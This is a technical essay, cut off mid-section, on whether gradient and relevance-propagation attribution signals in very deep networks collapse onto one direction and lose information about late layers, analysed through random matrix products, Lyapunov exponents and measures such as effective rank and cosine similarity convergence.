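# Do Backward Attribution Signals Lose Information About Late Layers in Very Deep Networks?

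## What a backward attribution signal is and what it can lose

Attribution methods explain one output of a neural network by giving each part of the input a score. In an image classifier, the parts are pixels and the output is the network's score for one class, such as "cat". In a language model, the parts are tokens (words or fragments of words) and the output is usually the score of one candidate for the next token. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) treats an attribution as a vector with one entry for each input feature's contribution to the chosen output. Engineers read these vectors as heatmaps to check, for example, whether a classifier relies on the animal or on the grass behind it. They also use attributions in procedures that correct spurious behaviour in vision models, steer text generation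 and locate the parts of a model that carry out a task (*Playing the Network Backward*, 2026).

Many attribution methods send a vector backward through the network, one layer at a time, from the output to the input. One pass scores all features at once, which takes much less computation than covering up features one by one and rerunning the network each time. But in a network of a hundred layers, the vector is multiplied by a hundred matrices on the way, and it may retain little information from the last layers by the time it reaches the input.

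### The chain of layer matrices

A layered network computes a sequence of vectors, starting from the input $h_0 = x$. Layer $l$ computes $h_l$ from $h_{l-1}$ using its trained weights $W_l$. Early layers are nearest the input, and late layers are nearest the output. After $L$ layers, the output to be explained is a single number $S = c^T h_L$, where the vector $c$ selects which output to explain. In a classifier, $c$ has a one at the chosen class and zeros elsewhere. In a language model, $c$ is the chosen token's row of the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

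The layer Jacobian $J_l$ is the matrix of first derivatives of $h_l$ with respect to $h_{l-1}$ at the given input. It describes how a small change in the vector entering the layer changes the vector leaving it. If a layer multiplies by $W_l$ and then applies a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, its Jacobian is $M_l W_l$, where $M_l$ is a diagonal matrix with a one for each neuron that is active at this input and a zero for each inactive neuron. Many networks, including all common language models, use residual layers, which add their result to the vector they received. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) gives the Jacobian of a residual layer as the identity matrix plus the derivative of the added part, $I + G_l$.

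By the chain rule, the gradient of the output with respect to the input is

$$g = J_1^T J_2^T \cdots J_L^T\, c .$$

A computer evaluates this product from the right. It sets $s_L = c$ and then computes $s_{l-1} = J_l^T s_l until it reaches $s_0 = g$. The vector $s_l$ is the backward signal at layer $l$. This method avoids computing the full matrix product. Writing out the Jacobian for one token of a language model takes as many backward passes as the hidden vector has entries, whereas the signal for one chosen output takes a single pass (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026, *Jacobian Scopes*).

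The gradient entry $g_i$ measures sensitivity, the rate at which $S$ changes when feature $i$ changes slightly. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each entry by the feature's value to give $x_i g_i$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this variant as the first-order term of a Taylor expansion around the zero input.

### Relevance rules as chains of other matrices

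Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced a method that starts from the output value itself instead of its derivative. It divides $S$ among the neurons one layer down, in proportion to what each contributed, then divides each neuron's share again, and so on to the input. In the basic rule, neuron $i$ receives

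$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{h_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} h_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j ,$$

where $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from it to neuron $j$ in the layer above, and $R_j$ is the relevance that $j$ already holds. (Implementations add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator so that it cannot vanish.) The fractions form a matrix $Z_l$ whose columns sum to one. Apart from what biases absorb, the total therefore stays equal to $S$ at every layer. The attribution is again a chain, $Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_L$ applied to a starting vector.

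For a ReLU network, this chain is equivalent to the gradient chain. Let $D_l$ be the diagonal matrix of the activations $h_l$. On the active neurons $Z_l = D_{l-1} J_l^T D_l^{-1}$, and inactive neurons receive no relevance. When the $Z_l$ are multiplied, each $D_l^{-1}$ cancels with the adjacent $D_l$, leaving $D_0 J_1^T \cdots J_L^T c$, which is gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues proved this equivalence. They also showed that for other activation functions $f$, the rule replaces the slope $f'(z)$ at each neuron with the ratio $f(z)/z$ and otherwise follows the chain rule. Rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently, such as the z+ rule, which passes back only the positive ones, produce matrices with quite different long-run behaviour.

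Guided backpropagation is an exception. It applies a ReLU to the backward signal itself, so its steps are nonlinear and no fixed matrix describes them.

### Where late weights enter

Cut the network at some layer $k$ and group the chain accordingly:

$$g = \left(J_1^T \cdots J_k^T\right) s_k , \qquad s_k = J_{k+1}^T \cdots J_L^T\, c .$$

The matrices in the bracket depend only on the input and the weights of layers 1 to $k$, so the weights above layer $k$ affect the input attribution only through $s_k$, the signal that arrives at layer $k$. The same holds for relevance rules, because $Z_l$ contains only $W_l$ and the activations below it, and for gradient times input, because the final multiplication by $x$ involves no weights. It also holds for guided backpropagation, with a nonlinear function in place of the bracket. All of these cases assume that early and late layers do not share weights.

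A singular value decomposition shows how much of $s_k$ gets through. Any matrix is a sum of channels, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. Write $v_i$, $u_i$ and $\sigma_i$ for these in the forward product $J_k \cdots J_1$, strongest first. Then

$$g = \sum_i \sigma_i \,\langle u_i, s_k\rangle\, v_i .$$

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expansion for a tool that reads a language model's hidden vectors through an averaged Jacobian. Here the strengths $\sigma_i$ and the directions $v_i$ come from the early layers, and only the overlaps $\langle u_i, s_k\rangle$ depend on the late ones. If $\sigma_1$ is far larger than the rest, almost every signal lies along $v_1$. In this state, called collapse, the late weights set the size and sign of the coefficient on $v_1$ but have almost no effect on which inputs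 the explanation highlights. Long matrix products approach collapse at a rate that depends on their Lyapunov exponents, the average logarithmic growth rates of their singular values per layer.

For example, suppose the early part of a network computes two neurons, $a = x_1 + x_2$ and $b = (1+\delta)x_1 + (1-\delta)x_2$, with $\delta = 0.001$. If the late layers use only $a$, the gradient is $(1, 1)$. If they use only $b$, it is $(1.001, 0.999)$. A viewer could not tell the two heatmaps apart. The late layers can produce a clearly different explanation only by subtracting nearly equal amounts. If they output $b - a$, the gradient is $(0.001, -0.001)$, so the two inputs have opposite effects on the output.

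A faithful explanation should be partly insensitive to late weights. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes the network as an early part $\phi(x)$ followed by a late part. If $\phi$ does not depend on a pixel, the network's output cannot depend on it either, so a faithful explanation should give that pixel zero whatever the late weights are. Collapse goes well beyond this because it also fixes the proportions among the pixels that $\phi$ does depend on.

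### Explaining a choice between two outputs

This loss matters in practice when someone wants to know why a network gave one answer and not another. In a classifier, the scores for "cat" and "dog" share every layer except the last, where each has its own row of weights. An explanation that ignores the last layer therefore cannot separate the two. Sixt and colleagues show that in VGG-16, an image network with 16 weight layers, one relevance rule produced practically the same heatmap for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". Software usually rescales heatmaps before displaying them, which also removes any difference in overall magnitude and leaves at most a difference in sign.

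The problem remains when the attribution explains a difference between two scores. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) takes the gradient of the difference between the score of the actual next token and that of an alternative, or foil. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) similarly explains the difference in score between two forms of a verb, where the evidence should lie on the verb's subject. This difference is the right quantity to explain, but using it only replaces $c$ with $c_1 - c_2$ in the chain, and a fully collapsed chain sends that vector along $v_1$ like any other.

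How serious this is depends on which matrix product has collapsed. If the product of the true Jacobians is close to rank one, the cat and dog outputs both respond to small input changes almost only along the same direction, and the gradient shows this accurately. The gradient may still explain the decision poorly, because the decision can depend on larger changes than a derivative covers. If only the product of a relevance rule's matrices has collapsed, the explanation loses a distinction between cat and dog that is present in the network.

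Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a randomization test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The test replaces trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output downward, and then recomputes the explanation. If the explanation hardly changes, it does not depend much on the replaced weights.

### Scores for late components

Whether an *input* attribution depends on late weights is a separate question from whether late components, such as neurons or whole layers, can *receive* attribution, but discussions of these methods often conflate the two. Under gradient times activation, the score of neuron $j$ in layer $k$ is its activation times the $j$-th entry of $s_k$. The signal $s_k$ has passed through only the matrices above layer $k$. For a neuron near the output, this product involves few matrices, and the rest of the backward pass through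 the layers below does not affect it.

A single backward pass can give informative scores to late neurons and then an uninformative heatmap at the input. Arras and colleagues note that relevance propagation decomposes a prediction down to individual neurons, so these intermediate scores can be kept. Conductance, which Sarpong and Commey describe, credits a hidden neuron with the part of the output change that flows through it as the input moves from a baseline to its actual value. By contrast, covering parts of an image and rerunning the network gives input scores that depend on every layer, but no scores for anything inside the network.

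### Three kinds of loss

*Exact loss* happens when a matrix in the chain is singular and so maps some nonzero signals to zero. The usual cause is inactive ReLUs. Each zero in $M_l$ deletes one entry of the backward signal, and higher numerical precision cannot recover it. In the two-neuron example, if $b$ sits behind an inactive ReLU, the gradient can only be a multiple of $(1, 1)$. This gradient is still correct, because an inactive neuron does not respond to small changes. *Transforming Rank* (2026) compares ReLU with the smooth activation functions GELU and SiLU, which weaken directions without removing them. In narrow feedforward blocks, the smooth functions left a higher effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry the signal. Skip connections also help, because $I + G_l$ is singular only if $G_l$ exactly cancels the identity along some direction. Exact loss is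 therefore mainly a concern for ReLU networks without skip connections.

*Loss by summation* happens at the end, when a method reduces the backward computation to one score per input. A language model's gradient has thousands of entries for every token. *ABLE* (2026) compares language models by their attributions on multiple-choice questions. It takes the dot product of a token's gradient with its embedding, the vector that represents the token at the input, so any change in the gradient perpendicular to the embedding does not affect the score. Liu and colleagues use the length of the gradient instead, which discards its direction.

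The derivative can also lose information because it is a sum. Ancona and colleagues explain that the derivative of an output with respect to an input adds up a product of weights and slopes for every path between the two, so a pair of paths contributing $+5$ and $-4$ gives the same total as a pair contributing $+1$ and $0$. *Playing the Network Backward* compares the distributions over paths directly and finds that they can differ greatly between a trained and a randomized network whose heatmaps look alike. Two similar heatmaps are therefore weak evidence that the chain itself has collapsed, since the difference may have survived all the way down the chain and disappeared in the last addition.

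*Loss by attenuation* is the hardest to define, because every matrix involved has an inverse and one could recover $s_k$ from $g$ with unlimited precision. But some parts of the signal are so much smaller than the others that they are lost to rounding or noise. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven decimal digits, while bfloat16, a format commonly used for language models, keeps between two and three. In bfloat16 the numbers 1.001 and 0.999 both round to 1, so the two gradients from the example become identical even though the matrix behind them is invertible.

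*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) reports the condition numbers of layer Jacobians in Llama 3.1 8B, a trained language model with 32 layers. The condition number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. It was around a million in the first five layers, between a hundred and a thousand in the middle ones, and between a hundred thousand and a million in the last twelve. A single layer can therefore shrink one direction a million times relative to another. The condition number somewhat exaggerates the potential loss, because one very weak direction is enough to make it huge even if the layer preserves all the others. For the direction of $g$, the ratio of the largest singular value to the next matters more. Even a modest ratio can compound across layers. At 1.5 per layer, it would reach about 430,000 over 32 layers if the strong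 directions of successive layers lined up perfectly.

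## Why long matrix products line up with one direction

In trained language models, the strongest directions of successive layers barely line up. In three models, Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 strongest output directions of each layer with the 64 strongest input directions of the next. The overlap was at or near 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is what random directions would give. Long products still usually collapse toward a single direction, but more slowly than they would if the layers lined up. Most of the theory concerns random matrices, but a few two-by-two examples are enough to show the mechanism.

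### Three two-neuron layers

Suppose every layer of a network has two neurons and the same Jacobian,

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix triples the vector $(1, 1)$ and leaves $(1, -1)$ unchanged. Every backward signal is a mixture of these two vectors, so its $(1, -1)$ part shrinks threefold per layer relative to its $(1, 1)$ part. After ten layers, the ratio between them is 1/59,049 of its starting value. A signal that starts as $(1, 0)$ arrives as $(29{,}525,\ 29{,}524)$, and one that starts as $(0, 1)$ arrives as $(29{,}524,\ 29{,}525)$, so the two would look identical when rescaled for display.

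Now take

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix rotates every vector by about 27 degrees and lengthens it by a factor of $\sqrt 5$. The backward pass uses the transpose, which lengthens vectors by the same factor but rotates them the other way. Because every vector is rotated and lengthened by the same amount, the angle between two signals never changes. After ten layers, the signals that began as $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are 3,125 times as long and still perpendicular.

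It is tempting to credit the negative entry, but

$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

has two negative entries and collapses exactly as fast as $P$. It triples $(1,-1)$ and leaves $(1,1)$ unchanged, so $(1,0)$ arrives as $(29{,}525,\ -29{,}524)$ and $(0,1)$ as $(-29{,}524,\ 29{,}525)$. These have opposite signs but lie along almost the same line. Signs alone therefore do not decide the matter. Positive entries do force collapse under mild conditions, which is important for the z+ rule, but a matrix with negative entries collapses too if its powers stretch one direction more than all others.

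### Lyapunov exponents

Real layers differ, so we need average rates. Furstenberg and Kesten (1960) proved in *Products of random matrices* that the first such rate exists. According to *Harry Kesten's work in probability theory* (2020), they had set out to extend Richard Bellman's results on random two-by-two matrices.

Their theorem assumes a stationary and ergodic sequence of square matrices. Stationary means that a run of layers has the same statistics wherever in the network it begins. Ergodic means that averages along one long sequence agree with averages over all possible sequences. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy both. The theorem also needs the expected value of $\max(0, \log\|J\|)$ to be finite, which rules out matrices so large, and so frequent, that they would make the average infinite. Here $\|J\|$ is the largest singular value. Then, with probability one,

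$$\frac{1}{L}\log \| J_L \cdots J_1 \| \;\to\; \lambda_1 .$$

The limit $\lambda_1$ is the top Lyapunov exponent. The theorem resembles the law of large numbers, but $\lambda_1$ is usually smaller than the average of the individual $\log\|J_l\|$, because the direction a layer stretches most rarely matches the direction that dominates the product of the previous layers.

Growth alone does not reveal collapse, since products of $R$ also grow exponentially. The multiplicative ergodic theorem, which Valery Oseledets proved in 1965 and published in 1968, provides the missing information. Under the same assumptions, it gives constants $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$, one for each dimension. It also divides the space into nested subspaces. A vector outside the largest proper subspace grows like $e^{\lambda_1 L}$, a vector inside it but outside the next grows at the next distinct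 rate, and so on. Filip (2017), in *Notes on the Multiplicative Ergodic Theorem*, illustrates the theorem with two fixed matrices and a coin flip that selects one at each step. The version in *Combining losing games into a winning game* (2015) allows exponents of $-\infty$, so it also covers matrices that send some vectors to zero, as ReLU masks do.

The second exponent has a concrete meaning. A matrix enlarges the area of a parallelogram by at most $\sigma_1\sigma_2$, the product of its two largest singular values. Barrientos and Malicet (2026), in *Limit theorems for random matrix products with a simple top Lyapunov exponent*, define $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$ as the growth rate of exactly this quantity. Subtracting, one gets

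$$\lambda_1 - \lambda_2 = \lim_{L\to\infty} \frac{1}{L}\log\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2},$$

so in a long product $\sigma_2/\sigma_1$ falls roughly like $e^{-L(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)}$. This difference is the exponent gap. For repeated copies of $P$ the exponents are $\log 3$ and $0$, and the gap is about 1.1. For $R$ both exponents equal $\tfrac12\log 5$ and the gap is zero.

### When the top exponent stands alone

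Oseledets's theorem allows $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2$, so collapse onto one direction needs further assumptions. The classical ones are strong irreducibility and contraction. A family of matrices is strongly irreducible if there is no finite collection of lines, planes or other proper subspaces that every matrix in the family maps into itself. *Regularity and convergence rates for the Lyapunov exponents of linear co-cycles* (2012) defines contraction to mean that suitable products, rescaled to norm one, come arbitrarily close to a rank-one matrix. Many papers call an equivalent condition "proximal". *Lyapunov exponents and stability properties of higher rank representations* (2020) attributes to Furstenberg the theorem that, for independent draws from a strongly irreducible family, $\lambda_1 > \lambda_2$ if and only if the family is proximal.

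Orthogonal matrices are the standard exception. They rotate or reflect without stretching, so every singular value of their product is one and contraction fails. Contraction also fails for multiples of rotations, such as $R$.

A second exception arises when all layers preserve the same subspaces. Suppose a coin toss at each layer chooses $P$ or $N$. Both matrices preserve the lines through $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, but each triples lengths along a different one, so the two exponents tie at $\tfrac12\log 3$ and the gap is zero. The ratio $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ at a given depth is 3 to the power of the absolute difference between the numbers of heads and tails. After 100 tosses that difference averages about 8, and $3^8$ is 6,561. At most depths the product is therefore close to rank one, so a zero gap does not guarantee that the signal keeps its information at any particular depth. The favoured direction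 depends on the tosses and can switch as layers are added.

Collapse also doesn't require strong irreducibility. *Impurity models and products of random matrices* (2016) points out that a single repeated matrix with two eigenvectors violates this condition, because it maps the line through each eigenvector to itself. Repeated copies of $P$ violate it for this reason and still collapse. Barrientos and Malicet drop the condition and assume only $\lambda_1 > \lambda_2$, independent invertible matrices from one distribution, and a bound on how often very large or nearly singular matrices occur. They prove that any two directions outside an exceptional subspace, which they call the equator, approach each other exponentially fast on average. For $P$ the equator is the line through $(1,-1)$, and a signal exactly on that line never turns toward $(1,1)$. Similarly, late layers that take the difference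 of two nearly equal neurons can still produce a different explanation.

The product collapses toward one direction even if neighbouring layers are not aligned. With an independent, uniformly random rotation between successive copies of $P$, each layer receives the signal at a random angle, so $\lambda_1$ is the average of $\log\|Pu\|$ over all unit vectors $u$ in the plane. This average equals the logarithm of the mean of the two singular values, here $\log 2$. The two exponents must add up to the logarithm of the determinant, $\log 3$, so $\lambda_2$ is $\log 1.5$ and the gap is $\log(4/3)$. The ratio of the product's larger singular value to its smaller one therefore grows by a factor of 4/3 per layer on average, instead of 3 without the rotations.

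For layers with a singular value ratio of 1.5, the same calculation gives a factor of 1.042 per layer, or 3.7 over 32 layers. This is multiplied by a factor of up to four that does not grow with depth. The product's singular value ratio would typically be around ten, compared with 430,000 under perfect alignment.

### How late layers lose control of the direction

For the whole forward product $M = J_L\cdots J_1$, the expansion into channels reads $g = M^T c = \sum_i \sigma_i \langle u_i, c\rangle\, v_i$. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between $c$ and $u_1$, and $\theta$ the angle between $g$ and $v_1$. The part of $g$ along $v_1$ has length $\sigma_1\|c\|\,|\cos\varphi|$, and the remainder is no longer than $\sigma_2\|c\|\,|\sin\varphi|$. Dividing gives

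$$|\tan\theta| \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}\,|\tan\varphi| .$$

The gradient therefore turns toward $v_1$ as $\sigma_2/\sigma_1$ shrinks, though this takes somewhat more layers in a wider network. In 4,096 dimensions, a random $c$ is nearly perpendicular to $u_1$, with $|\tan\varphi|$ typically between 60 and 100, so $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ may have to reach a hundred or more before $v_1$ dominates. With a gap of 0.1 per layer, the ratio takes about 46 layers to grow by a factor of a hundred.

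But $v_1$ comes from the whole product, late layers included, so the argument is incomplete until one knows how much those layers can move it. Add one more late layer with Jacobian $J$, and mark the new quantities with a prime. By the definition of singular vectors,

$$\sigma_1' v_1' = (JM)^T u_1' = M^T\left(J^T u_1'\right).$$

The new direction $v_1'$ is thus what the old chain makes of one particular backward signal, $J^Tu_1'$. Its component perpendicular to $v_1$ is at most $\sigma_2\|J\|$ before division by $\sigma_1'$, and $\sigma_1'$ is at least $\sigma_1$ times the smallest singular value of $J$. Therefore

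$$\sin\angle(v_1', v_1) \;\le\; \kappa(J)\,\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1} \;\approx\; \kappa(J)\, e^{-L(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)},$$

where $\kappa(J)$ is the condition number of the new layer. If the condition numbers stay bounded, each further layer moves $v_1$ by an exponentially smaller angle, and the movements caused by all later layers add up to the same order of magnitude. The direction settles at a rate of about $e^{-L(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)}$.

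Suppose a layer $D$ multiplies the second neuron by ten and leaves the first unchanged. Placing $D$ after ten copies of $P$, next to the output, turns $v_1$ by about 1/60,000 of a radian. Placing it before them, next to the input, turns $v_1$ by 39 degrees, from $(1,1)$ to approximately $(1,10)$.

The bound is useless when $J$ is singular, because $\kappa(J)$ is then infinite, and Jacobians with inactive ReLUs are singular. *Limit theorems for a strongly irreducible product of independent random matrices* (Péneau, 2024) covers this case. It assumes independent matrices from one strongly irreducible and proximal distribution whose products never become zero. It places new factors on the right, where $J_{L+1}^T$ enters the formula for $g$. For any rate $\alpha$ below the gap, the direction of a generic signal lies within $e^{-\alpha L}$ of a limiting line, except with a probability that falls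 exponentially in $L$. A signal is generic if no product of layers could map it exactly to zero. The result does not require a finite log moment.

When layers are added at the input end instead, all signals still converge toward a shared direction, but each new layer changes that direction. This is why the early layers keep their influence on the heatmap.

### Subtracting one explanation from another

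Subtracting the explanation for "dog" from the one for "cat" gives the same result as passing $c_{\text{cat}} - c_{\text{dog}}$ through the same chain. After collapse, this result also lies along $v_1$, unless $c_{\text{cat}} - c_{\text{dog}}$ is almost perpendicular to $u_1$.

Contrastive LRP, which Sixt and colleagues discuss, divides each heatmap by its sum before subtracting. This rescaling makes the leading terms cancel, leaving a remainder with a relative size of about $\sigma_2/\sigma_1$. But if $\sigma_2$ far exceeds $\sigma_3$, the early layers also fix the direction of the remainder, and the late layers again contribute only a size and a sign. For the Persian cat and the spaniel, with both heatmaps scaled to run from 0 to 1, the difference had an L1 norm (a measure of total absolute difference) of only 0.000371. Sixt and colleagues conclude that the method does not resolve the underlying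 problem.

In exact arithmetic, removing the common direction would let us tell the signals apart. Subtracting from $g$ its component along $v_1$ leaves the terms from $\sigma_2$ onward. After ten copies of $P$, this leaves $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ for the signal that began as $(1,0)$ and $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ for the one that began as $(0,1)$. In a wider network, we could then remove $v_2$, then $v_3$, and so on, and recover the whole signal if the product is invertible.

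Subtraction at the end cannot separate the signals once rounding has made them equal. After six layers the exact signals are $(365, 364)$ and $(364, 365)$. The bfloat16 format can store only even numbers in this range, so it rounds both to $(364, 364)$. In single precision the same happens after sixteen layers. People who compute Lyapunov exponents numerically avoid the problem by sending several vectors through the product together and making them perpendicular again every few steps, before rounding erases the weaker directions.

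### Measures of collapse

The ratio $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ is the most direct measure, but it ignores everything after the second singular value. A product with ten equally strong directions and one with a thousand both have a ratio of one. Two other measures use the whole list. Let $p_i = \sigma_i^2/\sum_j\sigma_j^2$ be the share of the squared singular values in direction $i$. Fernando and Guitchounts define the effective rank as

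$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),$$

the exponential of the entropy of these shares. The participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i\sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^4} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

The effective rank and the participation ratio both equal one for a matrix of rank one and $d$ for a $d \times d$ orthogonal matrix. By Jensen's inequality, the participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank, and it can be much smaller. If one direction holds half of the sum of squared singular values and a thousand others share the rest equally, the effective rank is 63 and the participation ratio is 4. An older definition of effective rank uses the singular values without squaring them, which gives larger numbers, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

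All of these measures require the singular values of the full product. Sixt and colleagues considered the ratio $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ but decided against it because computing the singular values of such a large matrix takes a lot of computation. Their alternative, cosine similarity convergence (CSC), needs only backward passes. It replaces the signal at a late layer with a vector of independent Gaussian numbers, sends it back to an earlier layer, repeats this with a second random vector, and takes the cosine between the two results. They used five random vectors for each of 200 images. In convolutional layers, they computed the cosine separately at each position of the feature map.

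An absolute or squared cosine near 1 indicates collapse. The sign is ignored because, under complete collapse, two random signals that pass through a linear chain arrive with opposite signs half of the time. The two signals sent through $N$, for example, arrive with opposite signs.

The squared cosine connects CSC to the participation ratio. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two Gaussian vectors, with coordinates $a_i$ and $b_i$ along the $u_i$. The signals that arrive are $M^Ta$ and $M^Tb$, and their inner product is $\sum_i\sigma_i^2a_ib_i$. Because the coordinates are independent with mean zero and variance one, the cross terms vanish on average and

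$$\mathbb E\left[\langle M^Ta, M^Tb\rangle^2\right] = \sum_i\sigma_i^4, \qquad \mathbb E\left[\|M^Ta\|^2\,\|M^Tb\|^2\right] = \Big(\sum_i\sigma_i^2\Big)^2 .$$

The squared cosine is the first bracket divided by the second, so its mean is roughly the ratio of the two averages, which is $1/\mathrm{PR}$. This approximation is exact for orthogonal matrices and for matrices of rank one. For matrices between these extremes, it can be noticeably off. In the example with one strong direction and a thousand weak ones, $1/\mathrm{PR}$ is 0.25, but the true mean squared cosine is about 0.12.

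CSC also depends on the number of dimensions at the layer where the signals arrive. In Sixt and colleagues' measurements, it jumped at the input because an image has only three colour channels, and even unrelated vectors in three dimensions have a mean squared cosine of one third. In addition, CSC describes random signals, but trained late layers might send back a very specific one.

### From infinite random products to a trained network

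The theorems establish that long random products normally collapse, with exceptions only in special cases. They are less conclusive about a given network, because its depth is finite and an exponent is a limit as depth goes to infinity. One can compute $\frac1L\log(\sigma_1/\sigma_2)$ for 32 layers, but the result is not guaranteed to be close to that limit. Péneau's error bounds contain constants that depend on the distribution of the matrices and could be large enough to make the bounds uninformative at realistic depths. Barrientos and Malicet show that the logarithm of the product's norm typically fluctuates around its expected growth by an amount proportional to $\sqrt L$, so the fluctuation relative to the growth shrinks only like $1/\sqrt L$.

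The limit also depends on width. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, follow the length of a fixed vector through a product of suitably scaled Gaussian matrices. The logarithm of the length tends to zero at any depth if the width goes to infinity first, but grows in magnitude in proportion to the depth if the depth goes to infinity first. The theorems of Furstenberg and Kesten and of Oseledets describe the second case, where width is fixed and depth is unlimited. A language model with 4,096 dimensions and 32 layers is much wider than it is deep, so its behaviour may be closer to the first.

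Layers also differ in kind, so their matrices may not share one distribution. *Non-stationary version of Furstenberg Theorem on random matrix products* (Gorodetski and Kleptsyn, 2022) allows each matrix its own distribution, provided that all the distributions come from one compact set and none of them sends a fixed collection of subspaces, or a fixed distribution over directions, to a predictable image. If the matrices are also independent and have determinant one, the expected logarithm of the product's norm grows at least linearly with depth, and the actual value stays close to the expected one. In two dimensions this implies collapse onto one direction, because the singular values multiply to one and the second must shrink as the first grows. Growth of the norm isn't enough to imply collapse in higher dimensions, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ could grow together while others shrink.

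Independence is the hardest assumption to defend. Even before training, the set of active ReLUs in one layer depends on the weights below it. Hanin and Nica show that, despite this dependence, the singular values of a randomly initialized ReLU network's Jacobian have the same distribution as if fair, independent coin tosses had decided which neurons were active. Some theorems also allow the matrices to form a Markov chain, in which each matrix depends on the one before. Guivarc'h's *On Contraction Properties for Products of Markov Driven Random Matrices* (2008) proves that the top exponent is still strictly larger than the rest if the chain's dependence on its past fades quickly enough and the matrices generate a large enough group. *Exponential growth of products of non-stationary Markov-dependent matrices* (2020) extends the result on norm growth to chains whose statistics change from step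 to step. Training creates more dependence than either result allows, because it adjusts every layer in response to all the others.

Such an adjustment could in principle undo a collapse. The matrices $P$ and $N$ are inverses of each other up to a factor of three, so ten layers of $P$ followed by ten of $N$ multiply to 59,049 times the identity. Each half alone is close to rank one, but the full product preserves every direction because the late half sends back signals almost exactly along $(1,-1)$, the equator of the early half. This would almost never happen with independent random layers, but no theorem rules it out for trained ones. Finding out whether a particular network's Jacobian product has collapsed therefore requires measuring it.

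## How width, depth and skip connections set the rate for gradients

Before training, a network's weights are independent random numbers, so one can calculate how fast its Jacobian product collapses. This section describes only networks at random initialization, and training can change the rate of collapse. The calculations also assume that the weights average zero. In matrices with only positive entries, such as those of the z+ rule, greater width speeds up collapse instead of slowing it.

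From here on, $N$ is the number of neurons in each layer and $L$ is the number of layers. The running example uses $N = 4{,}096$ and $L = 32$, which are typical of a mid-sized language model.

### Exact exponents for Gaussian layers

Suppose each layer multiplies its input by an $N \times N$ matrix of independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance $1/N$. This variance keeps the average squared length of a signal constant. The mathematician Charles Newman found every Lyapunov exponent of such a product in 1986. For this variance his formula, as stated by Kargin (2013), in *On the largest Lyapunov exponent for products of Gaussian matrices*, is

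$$\lambda_i = \tfrac12\left[\log\tfrac{2}{N} + \psi\!\left(\tfrac{N-i+1}{2}\right)\right].$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For large $z$ it is close to $\log z - 1/(2z)$.

The formula holds because a Gaussian matrix has the same statistics in every direction, so the amount by which a layer stretches a signal does not depend on what the other layers did to it. A unit vector leaves the layer with a squared length equal to the sum of $N$ squared standard Gaussians, divided by $N$. The top exponent is half the average logarithm of that quantity. The second exponent comes from the parallelogram spanned by two perpendicular unit vectors. Its base behaves like the single vector, but its height involves only $N-1$ squared Gaussians, because the part of the second vector that lies along the base adds no area. Each further exponent has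 one fewer squared Gaussian in its sum.

Losing one term out of $N$ lowers the logarithm by about $1/N$, and the factor of one half gives

$$\lambda_1 - \lambda_2 = \tfrac12\left[\psi\!\left(\tfrac N2\right) - \psi\!\left(\tfrac{N-1}{2}\right)\right] \approx \frac{1}{2N}.$$

With two neurons, the exact gap is $\log 2$, so $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ doubles with every layer on average. With 4,096 neurons, the gap is about 0.00012. Over 32 layers that adds up to $L/2N \approx 0.004$, so the ratio grows by 0.4 percent. A hundredfold increase would take about 38,000 layers, roughly nine times the width.

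These figures hold in the limit of infinite depth. Hanin and Paouris (2020) proved a version for finite products in *Non-asymptotic Results for Singular Values of Gaussian Matrix Products*. Once the depth $L$ is much larger than $N \log N$, where $N$ is the width, the ratio of the top two singular values, $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$, is at least $e^{cL/N}$ with high probability, for some constant $c$. So gradients collapse onto one direction only if the network is at least about as deep as it is wide.

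### Why the ratio of depth to width matters

An exponent computed from $L$ layers is an average over those layers, so it fluctuates from one random network to the next. For the largest exponents, this fluctuation is proportional to $1/\sqrt{NL}$, while the spacing between neighbouring exponents is proportional to $1/N$. The ratio of fluctuation to spacing is therefore about $\sqrt{N/L}$. The exponents overlap when this ratio is large, but stay separate when it is small, so that the largest one dominates.

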